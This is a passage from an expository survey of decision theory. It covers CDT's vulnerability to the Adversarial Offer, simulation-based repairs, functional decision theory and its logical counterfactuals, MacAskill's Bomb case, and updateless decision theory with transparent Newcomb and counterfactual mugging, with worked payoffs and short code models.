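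A buyer who picks either box finds $3 in it a quarter of the time. His expected gain is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so under EDT he should buy nothing.

CDT uses the buyer's probabilities before he takes his own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted box 1 and box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted no purchase. Then

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

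The probabilities that each box contains money add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. CDT values buying that box at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, so the buyer pays for it. Once he has paid, he can infer from his choice that the box is probably empty.

The seller can profit even if she predicts only slightly better than chance. If her accuracy is 1/2 + ε, she can replace the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55% accuracy, a prize of $2.10 costs the buyer 5.5 cents on average, though a buyer who follows CDT expects to gain at least 5 cents. XOR blackmail requires an honest Predictor who also knows an independent fact that matters greatly to the victim, so a developer deploying a CDT agent in a market has more reason to worry about the seller.

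Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A CDT buyer foresees that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he treats that purchase like any other event he forecasts. He expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays $0.20 to avoid it. He could have lost nothing by declining both offers.

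Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* contains a similar case. A brain scan has already predicted which of two boxes the agent will end up with, and the other box holds $1,000,000. The agent can choose a box now, or take $1,000 and choose in five minutes. According to CDT, at least one box offers an even chance or better of winning the million if the agent takes it now, but the scan has probably predicted the later choice, so an agent that waits will probably get the empty box. CDT therefore recommends declining the $1,000, and the agent ends up $1,000 poorer.

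Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* generalises the trick to decisions in which an act's causal and evidential expectations differ. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem initially thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty. While it takes both boxes, a bookmaker sells it a ticket that pays $1 if the closed box is full. CDT values the ticket at 50 cents. Once the agent has seen its own choice, it will sell the ticket back for about a cent if the Predictor is 99% accurate. This particular loss depends on the agent's initial uncertainty about its choice, because an agent certain that it would two-box would have valued the ticket at about a cent from the start. Demski has since changed his mind about how to interpret the argument.

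### Replies on behalf of CDT

Defenders of CDT could deny that anyone can set up the Adversarial Offer. Neal argues that in a related problem, someone who really reasoned by CDT would go back and forth between the options until the choice was effectively random, unless the Predictor had fantastic powers. A rule against random choices would then rule out CDT itself. He suggests that this might also make the Adversarial Offer impossible, but he doesn't show that it does.

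If a buyer can choose between the boxes with a coin that the seller can't predict, he finds money half the time and gains $0.50 on average. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin, because doing so is at best as good as choosing the better box. A buyer who breaks ties alphabetically therefore follows CDT and still loses. A seller who can see whether the buyer is using a coin can also empty the boxes when he does. Tossing the coin then causes the boxes to be empty, so CDT recommends against it and the buyer loses money as before. A buyer can't be unpredictable if he is a deterministic program whose code the seller has, or a program that samples its choices when she has both the code and the random seed.

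Another reply is that such cases lie outside CDT's scope, and that judging the theory by them is like judging a car by how it drives underwater. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this reply unattractive because the offer closely resembles the problem that is supposed to show CDT's strength. They also think people would still want a theory for predictable agents, including programs. This seems decisive for anyone choosing a theory for an AI agent, though a philosopher interested only in unpredictable people could resist it.

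A defender might instead accept the loss, since CDT often gives different advice at different times for good reason. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a commitment to one-boxing can affect the contents of the box only before the Predictor examines the agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller has already made her prediction by Monday. The only change is whether CDT treats the purchase as a present choice or a future event. The defence also applies only to the sale with the Monday offer, and a CDT agent loses money even in the simple sale.

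The remaining option is to repair CDT. One repair has the agent follow on Tuesday the plan it would have committed itself to on Monday. That avoids paying the $0.20, but it does nothing for the simple sale, which has no earlier decision. Another permits only choices that the agent would still endorse once it knew it was making them. In the Adversarial Offer no option passes this test without randomising: a buyer sure of buying box 1 would prefer box 2, and a buyer sure of buying nothing would want to buy. (The man who flees from Death to another city, and finds Death waiting there, has the same trouble.)

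In Oesterheld and Conitzer's most promising repair, the buyer considers several sets of probabilities instead of one, including a set on which box 1 is probably empty and a set on which box 2 is. He judges each option by the set that is worst for it, and so buys nothing. An agent following the repaired theory still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better by $1,000 on every set. However, the agent is much more cautious and may turn down ordinary gambles that a single set of reasonable probabilities would favor.

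### Could the agent be the simulation?

Neal argues that a CDT agent should one-box if it might be the Predictor's simulation. This approach keeps CDT's formula but changes what the agent believes about where it is. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine how far this idea extends.

They begin with a Predictor that is right 75% of the time. It could work by tossing a coin. On heads it fills the closed box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and copies the result. The agent therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails, first in the simulation and then in reality. Philosophers disagree about what an agent in this position should believe. If it keeps the probability of tails at 1/2, it has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. If it counts every occasion of choosing equally, the chance is 1/3.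 CDT recommends one-boxing in both cases, with an expected gain over two-boxing of about $249,000 in the first and $333,000 in the second.

The method also covers twins who are only loosely alike. In one example, Dorothea thinks that her twin Theodora tends to choose as she does but is never fully predictable. The probability that Theodora cooperates rises along a particular curve, from 1/6 to 5/6, as Dorothea's own probability of cooperating goes from 0 to 1. Theodora would match this curve if she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Theodora also has to choose twice, with no memory of the first time, so the model contains six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Counting them equally, Dorothea gives herself a 1/7 chance of being real. Cooper and colleagues prove that, with beliefs of this kind, CDT permits the policy that looked best beforehand,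 by a standard that takes into account what the policy is evidence of, though it may also permit worse ones.

The main objection is that an agent may have good evidence that it isn't a simulation, and nobody in the example is simulating Dorothea. Suppose an agent that handles payments can check a live bank account, and the Predictor can't fake the check. After the check, the agent gives no weight to being simulated, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. If a careless Predictor had simulated the agent only without access to the account, it would have seen the agent take one box, and the agent would leave with $1,001,000. A careful Predictor would work out from the code that the agent takes both boxes after a successful check and would leave the $1,000,000 box empty, so the CDT agent would lose $1,000,000 because it could verify that it was real.

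Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with a prediction of itself even if nobody runs a simulation. Whether something counts as "me" might depend only on how it behaves, and an accurate prediction matches the agent's behavior. Their formal model leaves out what the agent observes, so it doesn't distinguish a copy with the same experiences from something that merely makes the same choices. The suggestion would answer the objection, but the payments agent would have to take seriously that it might be part of somebody's forecast while it is looking at a real bank balance, which is much harder to accept than ordinary uncertainty about whether it is in a test.

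The approach also works only if the forecast varies smoothly with the agent's policy. A Predictor that forecasts whichever act is more likely doesn't meet this condition, because its forecast jumps when the probability of one-boxing passes one half. Cooper and colleagues show that in some cases with such jumps, no reasonable beliefs the agent could have about being a simulation would make CDT always agree with the best policy. Even where the approach works, the agent influences either its physical act or the forecast, without knowing which. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with theories on which a single choice settles both.

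## Choosing the output of one's decision function

An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) chooses the output of its decision function and imagines the outputs of its twins and simulations changing to match. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a theory under which an agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem, a combination that Gibbard and Harper had ruled out.

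### The rule and its graph

FDT uses this rule:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E( V | do(F = a) )

The inputs are the agent's probabilities P, a graph G of what depends on what, and the agent's observations x. V is the utility of the outcome, and E gives its expected value. F is a node in the graph that stands for the output of FDT on these same inputs. The operation do(F = a) sets this node directly to the act a, and argmax_a picks the act with the highest expected utility. The agent is therefore computing a function whose output is also a variable, F, in its model of the world.

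In Newcomb's problem, F has one arrow to the agent's act and another to the prediction, like the node for the decision rule in the causal graph described earlier. A CDT agent intervenes on the act, which removes the arrow from F to the act and leaves the prediction unchanged. An FDT agent intervenes on F, so both the act and the prediction change. If the Predictor is right 99% of the time, setting F to one-boxing gives an expected $990,000, and setting it to two-boxing gives $11,000.

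Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between F and the prediction *subjunctive dependence*. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7,336 when someone enters 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other, because both displays depend on the same sum. If a scribe copies down what one calculator shows, her note also depends on the sum, so causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. But if both calculators happen to be pink, neither color depends on the other, since if one had been green, the other would still be pink.

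In the smoking lesion problem, F, the output of the agent's decision function, has an arrow to smoking but none to the lesion or the cancer. The probability of cancer is therefore the same for both acts, and FDT recommends smoking, as CDT does. This is true even if the lesion works by changing how people decide, because the arrow then runs from the lesion to F, and intervening to set F removes that arrow.

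Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with a test. A CDT agent that is offered a binding commitment to one-box before the prediction is made will accept, because the commitment makes the million more likely. The same agent will refuse a binding commitment never to smoke, because that commitment doesn't affect its health. The two problems must therefore differ in some way that matters to a decision, even though their probabilities can be identical.

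FDT also avoids the losses described earlier for the other two theories. In XOR blackmail, the homeowner compares the expected losses from a policy of paying and a policy of refusing, as they stand before any letter arrives. Refusing has the lower expected loss, so she refuses. In the Adversarial Offer, if the seller's forecast comes from a model of the buyer's reasoning, the buyer expects to lose money on either box and buys neither.

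### Parfit's hitchhiker

CDT and EDT both do badly in a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values her survival at $1,000,000. Once the agent has reached the city, should she pay?

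CDT recommends keeping the money, because paying now can't affect whether the driver rescued her. EDT recommends the same, because it uses the agent's probabilities given everything she has observed, including that she is in the city. Learning that she will pay would then tell her only that she will be $1,000 poorer. An agent who follows either theory and can foresee what she will do can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will almost always leave her in the desert.

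Under FDT, the observation "I am in the city" enters only as the input x. It tells the agent which output she is choosing, but she still counts the cases in which the driver leaves her behind. If the driver is equally accurate about people who will pay and people who won't, the expected values are

pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

refuse: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

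So FDT recommends paying. For the same reason, it recommends one-boxing in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. The Predictor puts the million in only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes, even though the two problems have the same structure. They suggest this is because the money stands out in Newcomb's problem and death stands out in the desert, where refusing to pay also means betraying someone who saved your life.

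Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for leaving the $1,000 is that agents who do so nearly always find the million. They add that CDT and EDT agents would both commit to one-boxing if they had advance notice, and that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold so that it couldn't see the boxes. Some causal decision theorists accept that it can be rational to make a commitment and rational to break it later if one can, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the correct theory should recommend its own continued use.

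### Supposing that a function returns something else

A deterministic function has only one output for each input. If FDT returns one-boxing on certain inputs, it is mathematically impossible for it to return two-boxing on them. Yet FDT's rule requires the agent to work out what would happen if it did. A claim about what would happen in such an impossible case is a *logical counterfactual*. Philosophers also call conditionals with impossible antecedents *counterpossibles*. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* treats the need for a theory of them as a separate challenge from FDT's counterintuitive advice.

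FDT's proponents admit that they have no such theory. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares add that a full version of FDT would also need a theory of when two algorithms are similar.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), gives three reasons to think the gap is serious. The first is that mathematicians suppose impossible things, such as that there is a largest prime, to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the closed box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. The second is that an agent making the supposition presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which rules the supposition out, so its beliefs violate the laws of probability.

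The third concerns whether we can suppose that FDT returns a different act in one problem while holding fixed what it returns in others. If we can't, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People can also, to some extent, notice when others are predicting them and account for it. But the analogy with mathematics covers only part of the problem. An agent that hasn't finished deciding doesn't know its own output, just as a mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is true, but this ignorance doesn't determine what else would change if a fixed output were different.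 An agent that searches for proofs about its own output can also be badly misled.

### The cat-belling argument

The blogger jessicata (2026) argues in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* that the difficulty is philosophical as well as technical. The title refers to the fable in which mice agree that a bell on the cat would save them, but none of them can put it there.

If a standard theory of arithmetic or sets is consistent and can prove basic facts about programs, then whenever a program halts, the theory proves what it outputs. In a logical counterfactual, we suppose something false about such a program, for example that it returns 1 when it actually returns 0. Since the theory proves that the program returns 0, adding the supposition produces a contradiction. We could avoid this by giving up part of the theory, but the program doesn't determine which part we should give up.

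Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a related problem with the graph G. Researchers can work out causal structure from observation and experiment, for instance by giving a drug to only some patients, but nobody can run a trial in which FDT returns a different output from the one it actually returns on the same inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding a method for working out logical dependence perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. jessicata argues that the problem is not well posed and so has no solution. She concludes that counterfactuals in which FDT returns a different output do not exist, and that FDT is therefore ill-defined. She is criticizing the 2017 rule and explicitly excludes updateless decision theory.

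Her earlier critique, *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, contains a simpler version of the worry, which is that reasoning about an incoherent world eventually leads to a contradiction. An agent that stops early may get a sensible answer, but it needs some reason to stop at that point.

### Replies that use a smaller model

One reply is that a counterfactual can have a definite answer within a limited model, even if the complete description of the world rules it out. The blog post *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) illustrates this with a parable. A customer sues a delivery robot that guarantees the shortest route but took an hour. In his simulation of the launch, a different starting velocity delivers the pizza in 15 minutes.

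The robot objects that a realistic simulation would include the whole station and the robot's own programming, and that the faster launch never happens in such a simulation. The judge accepts the customer's simulation because it is the standard tool for planning. A robot that tries to plan with the full simulation sees only itself starting another simulation, which starts another, until the memory runs out.

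The parable doesn't mention FDT, but it suggests that an agent can still plan when the antecedent is impossible. The robot can leave its own programming out of the model and treat the launch as a free input. But the pizza case is easier than Newcomb's problem because nobody in it forecasts the robot's choice. With a Predictor, the modeler must also decide whether changing the free input changes the forecast.

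Writing FDT as a search over programs makes that decision explicit. The environment is a program that takes the agent's policy as an input and returns a payoff:

```
def newcomb(policy):
    forecast = policy()
    closed_box = 1000000 if forecast == "one" else 0
    choice = policy()
    return closed_box if choice == "one" else closed_box + 1000
```

The agent tries each available policy and follows the one with the highest return. One-boxing returns $1,000,000 and two-boxing returns $1,000. No contradiction arises, because anyone can run a program on different inputs. To model CDT, we would replace the second call to `policy()` with a free choice made after the forecast. That model would be accurate if, say, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in the agent's hardware at the last moment and the Predictor couldn't foresee it.

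The search works for a Predictor that runs the agent's policy. If the Predictor instead used a small model trained to imitate the agent, the first line would call a separate program, `imitator()`, and the search would recommend two-boxing even if the imitator were right 99% of the time. To get one-boxing, the programmer would have to count the imitator as a copy of the policy. Deciding whether to do so is the same as deciding whether to draw an arrow from F to the forecast. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* similarly describes the problem as finding out which processes subjunctively depend on which others.

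Schwarz suggests dropping impossible suppositions. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is an ordinary possibility. This would probably work with a Predictor that has examined the agent, because it would have found something different in a different kind of agent. It is less clear that it would work for twins, because if one copy of a model had been a different kind of agent, the other copy might have stayed the same.

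Defenders of FDT also reply that CDT has the same problem. If the agent is a deterministic program, CDT too must consider an act that the program will not produce. Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT has the agent imagine an impossible situation, in which the physical act changes but the output of the decision function does not. Schwarz disagrees, saying that when we ask what would happen if the agent one-boxed, we imagine its decision function returning one-boxing. But if that function is a fixed mathematical object, his scenario is impossible too, so his reply requires that the way the agent decides could have been different.

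### The Bomb case

Many philosophers would reject FDT's advice even if there were a complete theory of logical counterfactuals. William MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that FDT sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another.

His best-known example is the Bomb case, which *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* also describes. An agent must take one of two transparent boxes. Right costs $100 and Left is free, but the agent can see a live bomb in Left. The Predictor puts a bomb in Left if it forecasts that the agent would take Right on seeing one, and otherwise leaves Left empty. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never again face a choice that anyone has predicted.

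FDT recommends taking Left and dying in the explosion. If F is set to "Left", the Predictor almost certainly left the box empty, and the agent pays nothing. Even if the agent values its life at $10 trillion, a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of losing it has an expected cost of only a hundred-billionth of a dollar. If F is set to "Right", the agent almost certainly loses $100.

Defenders reply that we should judge a choice by the probabilities that define the problem. The Bomb story begins after an extremely rare error and describes only the agent who suffers from it. In all the other cases, agents who would take Left save $100. A critic can accept these figures and still say that the agent in front of the bomb isn't in any of those other cases. It knows that it will die if it takes Left and live if it takes Right.

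Another defence is that the agent may be the Predictor's simulation, an idea that *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* discusses for Newcomb's problem. In the Bomb case, an agent disposed to take Left will almost never see a real bomb, so if it sees a bomb, it can conclude that it is probably in the simulation. An agent disposed to take Right sees a bomb both in the simulation and in reality, so it has much more reason to fear that the bomb is real. The defence therefore gives a reason to take Left only to an agent that would already take it. It also depends on the Predictor using a simulation that feels real, which the story doesn't require.

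In the comments on his post, Schwarz considers a broader form of this idea, which doesn't need a simulation. A defender of FDT had argued that someone being blackmailed may be a merely hypothetical version of himself, whose choice determines what happens to the real one. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

FDT can require an agent to make a sacrifice even when no Predictor has made an error. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 deterministic agents that decide in the same way but have different serial numbers. If any of them pays $1 to volunteer, everyone who didn't volunteer gets $1,000,000, while volunteers get nothing. A version of FDT that selects a policy can select one under which only agent 1 volunteers. Before learning its number, each agent expects to gain almost $999,000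 from this policy. Agent 1 then pays $1 knowing that it will receive nothing. The post tentatively suggests that agents using the version of FDT that selects single acts would never volunteer.

### When two systems compute the same function

MacAskill also objects that FDT fails to recommend one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Neal's Predictor, for example, bases its forecast on how earlier people in the agent's category chose, without computing the agent's decision function. Unless those people used the same function, F has no arrow to the forecast and FDT recommends two-boxing. FDT's defenders can accept this, since such a Predictor is more like the lesion than like a simulation. But then they can't rely on the argument that one-boxers leave with more money, because one-boxers also leave with more money when they face this Predictor.

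Another objection is that FDT's advice can change abruptly when the situation has hardly changed. A series of Predictors, all 99% accurate, could begin with one that uses a table of traits and end with one that runs an exact copy of the agent, with models in between that imitate more and more of the agent's reasoning. If each Predictor either computes the agent's function or doesn't, FDT's recommendation switches at some point in the series, and it is unclear what would determine that point.

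Defenders reply that the idea of similar reasoning can be useful without having sharp limits. Yudkowsky and Soares allow an imperfect model or an unreliable agent to weaken the dependence without removing it. One way to express this is to let s be the increase in the probability that the Predictor forecasts one-boxing when F changes from two-boxing to one-boxing. One-boxing is then better if

1,000,000 × s > 1,000

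or s > 0.001. The exact degree of similarity rarely matters at these stakes, because even a small chance that the imitator follows the agent's function is enough. In the small twin prisoner's dilemma described earlier, by contrast, s must exceed 1/2 for cooperation to be better. Two engineers could then reasonably disagree about whether a similar model is similar enough, and, as with the sampled twins, a match rate wouldn't settle it.

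### Do FDT agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that FDT agents get more of what they want. Causal decision theorists have long answered that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that for any theory, even "choose the act that comes first in the alphabet", one can invent a problem that rewards it. They regard a problem as unfair if it rewards agents for how they decide. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the Predictor responds only to what the agent will choose, so any kind of agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

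Schwarz replies that Yudkowsky and Soares's notion of fairness favors FDT. It requires the outcome to depend only on the agent's actual and counterfactual behavior in the problem. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem fails this test, because the payoff also depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect.

The comparison changes again if we look only at agents already in a given situation. Among people who can see $1 million in a transparent box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. FDT agents do better when we also count how often each kind of agent gets into that situation. Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should count this, but he doesn't think it shows which choice is rational.

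His Procreation case is meant to show that FDT can do worse even over a lifetime. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he might never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. Followers of CDT in the same position would have no children and live happier lives.

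A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that the father must have had the same reason, as must the grandfather and everyone before him, in an endless regress. The commenter adds that even if a son's choice only makes his father's choice more likely, FDT still does better because it makes the son's existence more likely. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT does better here. The dispute is partly about whom to count, because FDT produces more descendants, but those who exist are less happy than they would have been under CDT.

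Schwarz would instead design a successful agent by keeping CDT and changing what the agent wants. In his prisoner's dilemma, twins who both stay silent serve one year each, and twins who both confess serve five each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. The sentences therefore total two years if both stay silent and ten otherwise. A twin who cares as much about the other's sentence as her own compares these totals, so CDT permits silence and never favors confessing. Similarly, an agent with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer.

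This agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz accepts this drawback because he thinks such situations almost never arise in a world like ours. That assumption is reasonable for people but much less safe for a program whose customers or competitors can run a copy of it.

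## Choosing a policy before seeing anything

When an FDT agent pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem, it gives weight to the possibility of dying in the desert, even though it can see that it has escaped. Updateless decision theory (UDT) makes this a general rule. A UDT agent compares policies using only its prior, without using observations to rule out possibilities. It then does what the best policy prescribes for what it has observed.

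### From single outputs to whole policies

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI that has its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data. The AI must return a string Y. Dai treats the world as a program that calls S as a subroutine, possibly in several places, because a Predictor's simulation may call it too. When the AI chooses Y, it determines what every call to S with input X returns.

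McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for this first version, UDT1:

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

Each E is a complete record of one way the programs the agent cares about might run, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that they would run that way if the algorithm returned Y on input X. Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition" and doesn't specify how it would work. The agent uses X to identify which output it is choosing, but doesn't use it to remove any worlds from the sum.

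In February 2010, Dai described a game that UDT1 gets wrong. Someone copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each copy its number. Without communicating, each copy picks A or B. Each gets $10 if they pick different letters and nothing otherwise.

Copy 1 has to work out what its choice implies about copy 2's. Both letters are worth nothing if copy 2 would pick the same one, and $10 if copy 2 would pick the other. Either way the letters are worth the same, so copy 1 might as well pick A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also picks A, so neither gets paid. A UDT1 agent could avoid this if its mathematical intuition happened to link 1 with A and 2 with B, but the theory does not provide that link.

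Dai's repair, UDT1.1, compares complete mappings f from inputs to outputs:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

The agent finds the best mapping f* and returns f*(X) for its input X. The game with the numbered copies has four mappings. Two give both copies the same letter and are worth nothing. The other two are worth $10 to each copy, and because the copies run the same code, they break the tie the same way. If they settle on "1 picks A, 2 picks B", both get paid. Comparing the mappings doesn't require the input, so the agent can do it once and look up its answers afterwards.

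### When updating is harmless

An updateless agent still responds to what it sees. Dai illustrates this with an urn that contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color drawn. The policy with the best average score is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. An agent that updated after every draw would state the same probabilities.

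To see when the two approaches differ, let w be a way the world might be, including how any coins land and whether the Predictor makes a mistake. Let P(w) be its prior probability, and u(w, π) the utility of what happens in w if the agent follows policy π. UDT maximizes

V(π) = Σ P(w) · u(w, π)

Suppose that the policy doesn't affect what the agent observes, and that the payoff in each world depends only on what the policy prescribes for the observation the agent makes there. The sum then splits into a separate part for each observation x:

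V(π) = Σ_x P(x) · Σ_w P(w | x) · u(w, π(x))

The agent can maximize each part separately, and the inner sum is what an updating agent would calculate after seeing x. The agent therefore loses nothing by updating unless one of the two assumptions fails. The first fails in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and the second in a problem called counterfactual mugging.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

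In the transparent version described earlier, the Predictor supplies the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing it. The agent may see the million or an empty box, and may take or leave the $1,000 in each case, which makes four policies. If the Predictor is right 99% of the time about every policy, their expected values are:

| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Expected value |
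|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

An agent that follows UDT chooses the policy in the top row. An agent that follows CDT or EDT and sees the million compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. It would also take the $1,000 if the other box were empty, so it follows the policy in the third row. It makes no error in reasoning about the boxes in front of it, but it sees the million in only one game in a hundred.

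In a stranger variant, the Predictor fills the box if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing the box *empty*. UDT recommends leaving the $1,000 if the box is empty and taking everything if it is full. With 99% accuracy, this policy is worth $990,990, while always taking the $1,000 is worth $11,000. If the Predictor were perfect, an agent with this policy would always find the box full, so it would never have to leave the $1,000.

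### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A Predictor known to be honest tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the Predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the Predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it forecasts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns of this only after the coin has landed tails.

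Dai's 2009 post writes the problem as a program, with heads and tails the other way round. In Nesov's version, for an agent that starts with $100, it would be:

```
def mugging(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "tails" and S("tails") == "pay":
        balance -= 100
    if coin == "heads" and forecast(S, "tails") == "pay":
        balance += 10000
    return balance
```

The agent's answer to "tails" matters in both branches. If the forecast is always right, the policies of paying and refusing have these expected gains:

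pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

refuse: $0

An agent that updates on seeing tails raises the probability of tails from 0.5 to 1 and lowers that of heads from 0.5 to 0. Paying is then worth −$100, so it refuses. Updating costs the agent money here because it gives the $10,000 a weight of zero, even though the agent's answer on tails determines whether the Predictor would pay it on heads. An EDT agent also refuses because it already knows how the coin landed, just as it refuses to pay in Parfit's hitchhiker.

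Paying can be the better policy even if the Predictor is imperfect. Let s be the probability that it predicts payment for an agent that would pay, minus the probability that it predicts payment for an agent that would refuse. Paying is better if 0.5 × $10,000 × s is more than 0.5 × $100, which is true whenever s exceeds 1%.

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls CDT and EDT "dynamically inconsistent" in this problem, because their followers would agree to pay if asked beforehand but refuse when the time came. It adds that an AI with such inconsistencies has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

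### Paying for something that didn't happen

Nesov admits that handing over the $100 seems absurd, because the coin has landed, the agent will never see the $10,000, and the Predictor won't return. He also rules out the idea that a luckier version of the agent gets the money in a parallel world, by stipulating that the coin lands tails in nearly all of them.

A commenter on his post defends paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and the Predictor had said, "I would have given you $10,000, but I foresaw that you would refuse to pay." You would then wish you were the kind of person who pays, and you have to pay when asked to be that kind of person. Another commenter answers that the coin has already landed tails, so heads and tails are no longer equally likely. The wish shows that it is better to be disposed to pay. Causal decision theorists can accept this without calling the act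 of paying rational, as they do for one-boxing.

Another argument for paying uses a symmetrical version of the game. Whichever way the coin lands, the Predictor asks for $100 and then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid on the other result. An agent that would pay on both results gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, while an agent that refuses because it cares only about the actual result gets nothing.

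However, EDT can also recommend paying in this game, even though it updates. If an agent knows that it would do the same on either result, its payment is evidence that it would have paid on the other one. To weaken that evidence, the Predictor could ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads. The agent could no longer assume that it would respond to both requests in the same way, but an agent that pays either way would still gain $9,800 on tails or $9,900 on heads.

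*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* argues that the same advice is easier to accept if we think of following it as cooperating with our past selves. Someone who keeps a burdensome promise doesn't have to pretend that keeping it now brings a benefit. But in Nesov's story, the agent had never heard of the offer before the coin landed, so it would have to keep a promise that its past self would have made but never did.

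The objection is weaker for a company that runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each of which meets the Predictor with its own coin. If all of them would pay, about 500 lose $100 and about 500 receive $10,000, so the company gains about $4.95 million. Some copies then actually receive the money from heads, and it goes to the same owner that bears the losses. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about its own account or that meets the Predictor once.

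### Which prior?

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) traces the 0.5 in the calculation to the Predictor's statement that the coin was fair. The agent therefore relies on that statement but sets aside the Predictor's statement that the coin landed tails. A strict version of UDT would instead start from a prior over all the coins and Predictors the agent might ever meet.

This matters because other Predictors might reward the opposite policy. One of Nesov's commenters invents a rival Predictor who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the mugger. Let p be the prior probability of meeting the rival instead of the mugger. Paying the mugger is the better policy if

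$4,950 × (1 − p) > $10,000 × p

or p is below about 33%. An agent that updates can forget about the rival once it has met the mugger, but an updateless agent can't. Others in the discussion reply that for every such rival we can imagine another with the opposite rule, and that the two cancel out. They do so only if the prior gives them equal weight.

A poor prior can also make the agent give up money for the sake of possible worlds that it should have considered very unlikely. Suppose the Predictor uses a scientific hypothesis in place of the coin. It asks for $100 if the hypothesis is false, and if the hypothesis is true, it pays $10,000 to agents who would have paid had it been false. An agent whose prior dates from before it knew any science might give the hypothesis a probability of 50%, when a chemist would have given it 0.1%. The policy of paying gains $4,950 on average under the agent's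 prior but loses $89.90 under the chemist's. The agent will still pay after it has read all of chemistry, even if it uses that knowledge in other decisions.

Soto (2024), commenting on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, grants that an agent that simply wants to maximize expected value under a given prior should be updateless, but he thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they would be stuck with bad priors. They might also rush to make commitments before learning about one another.

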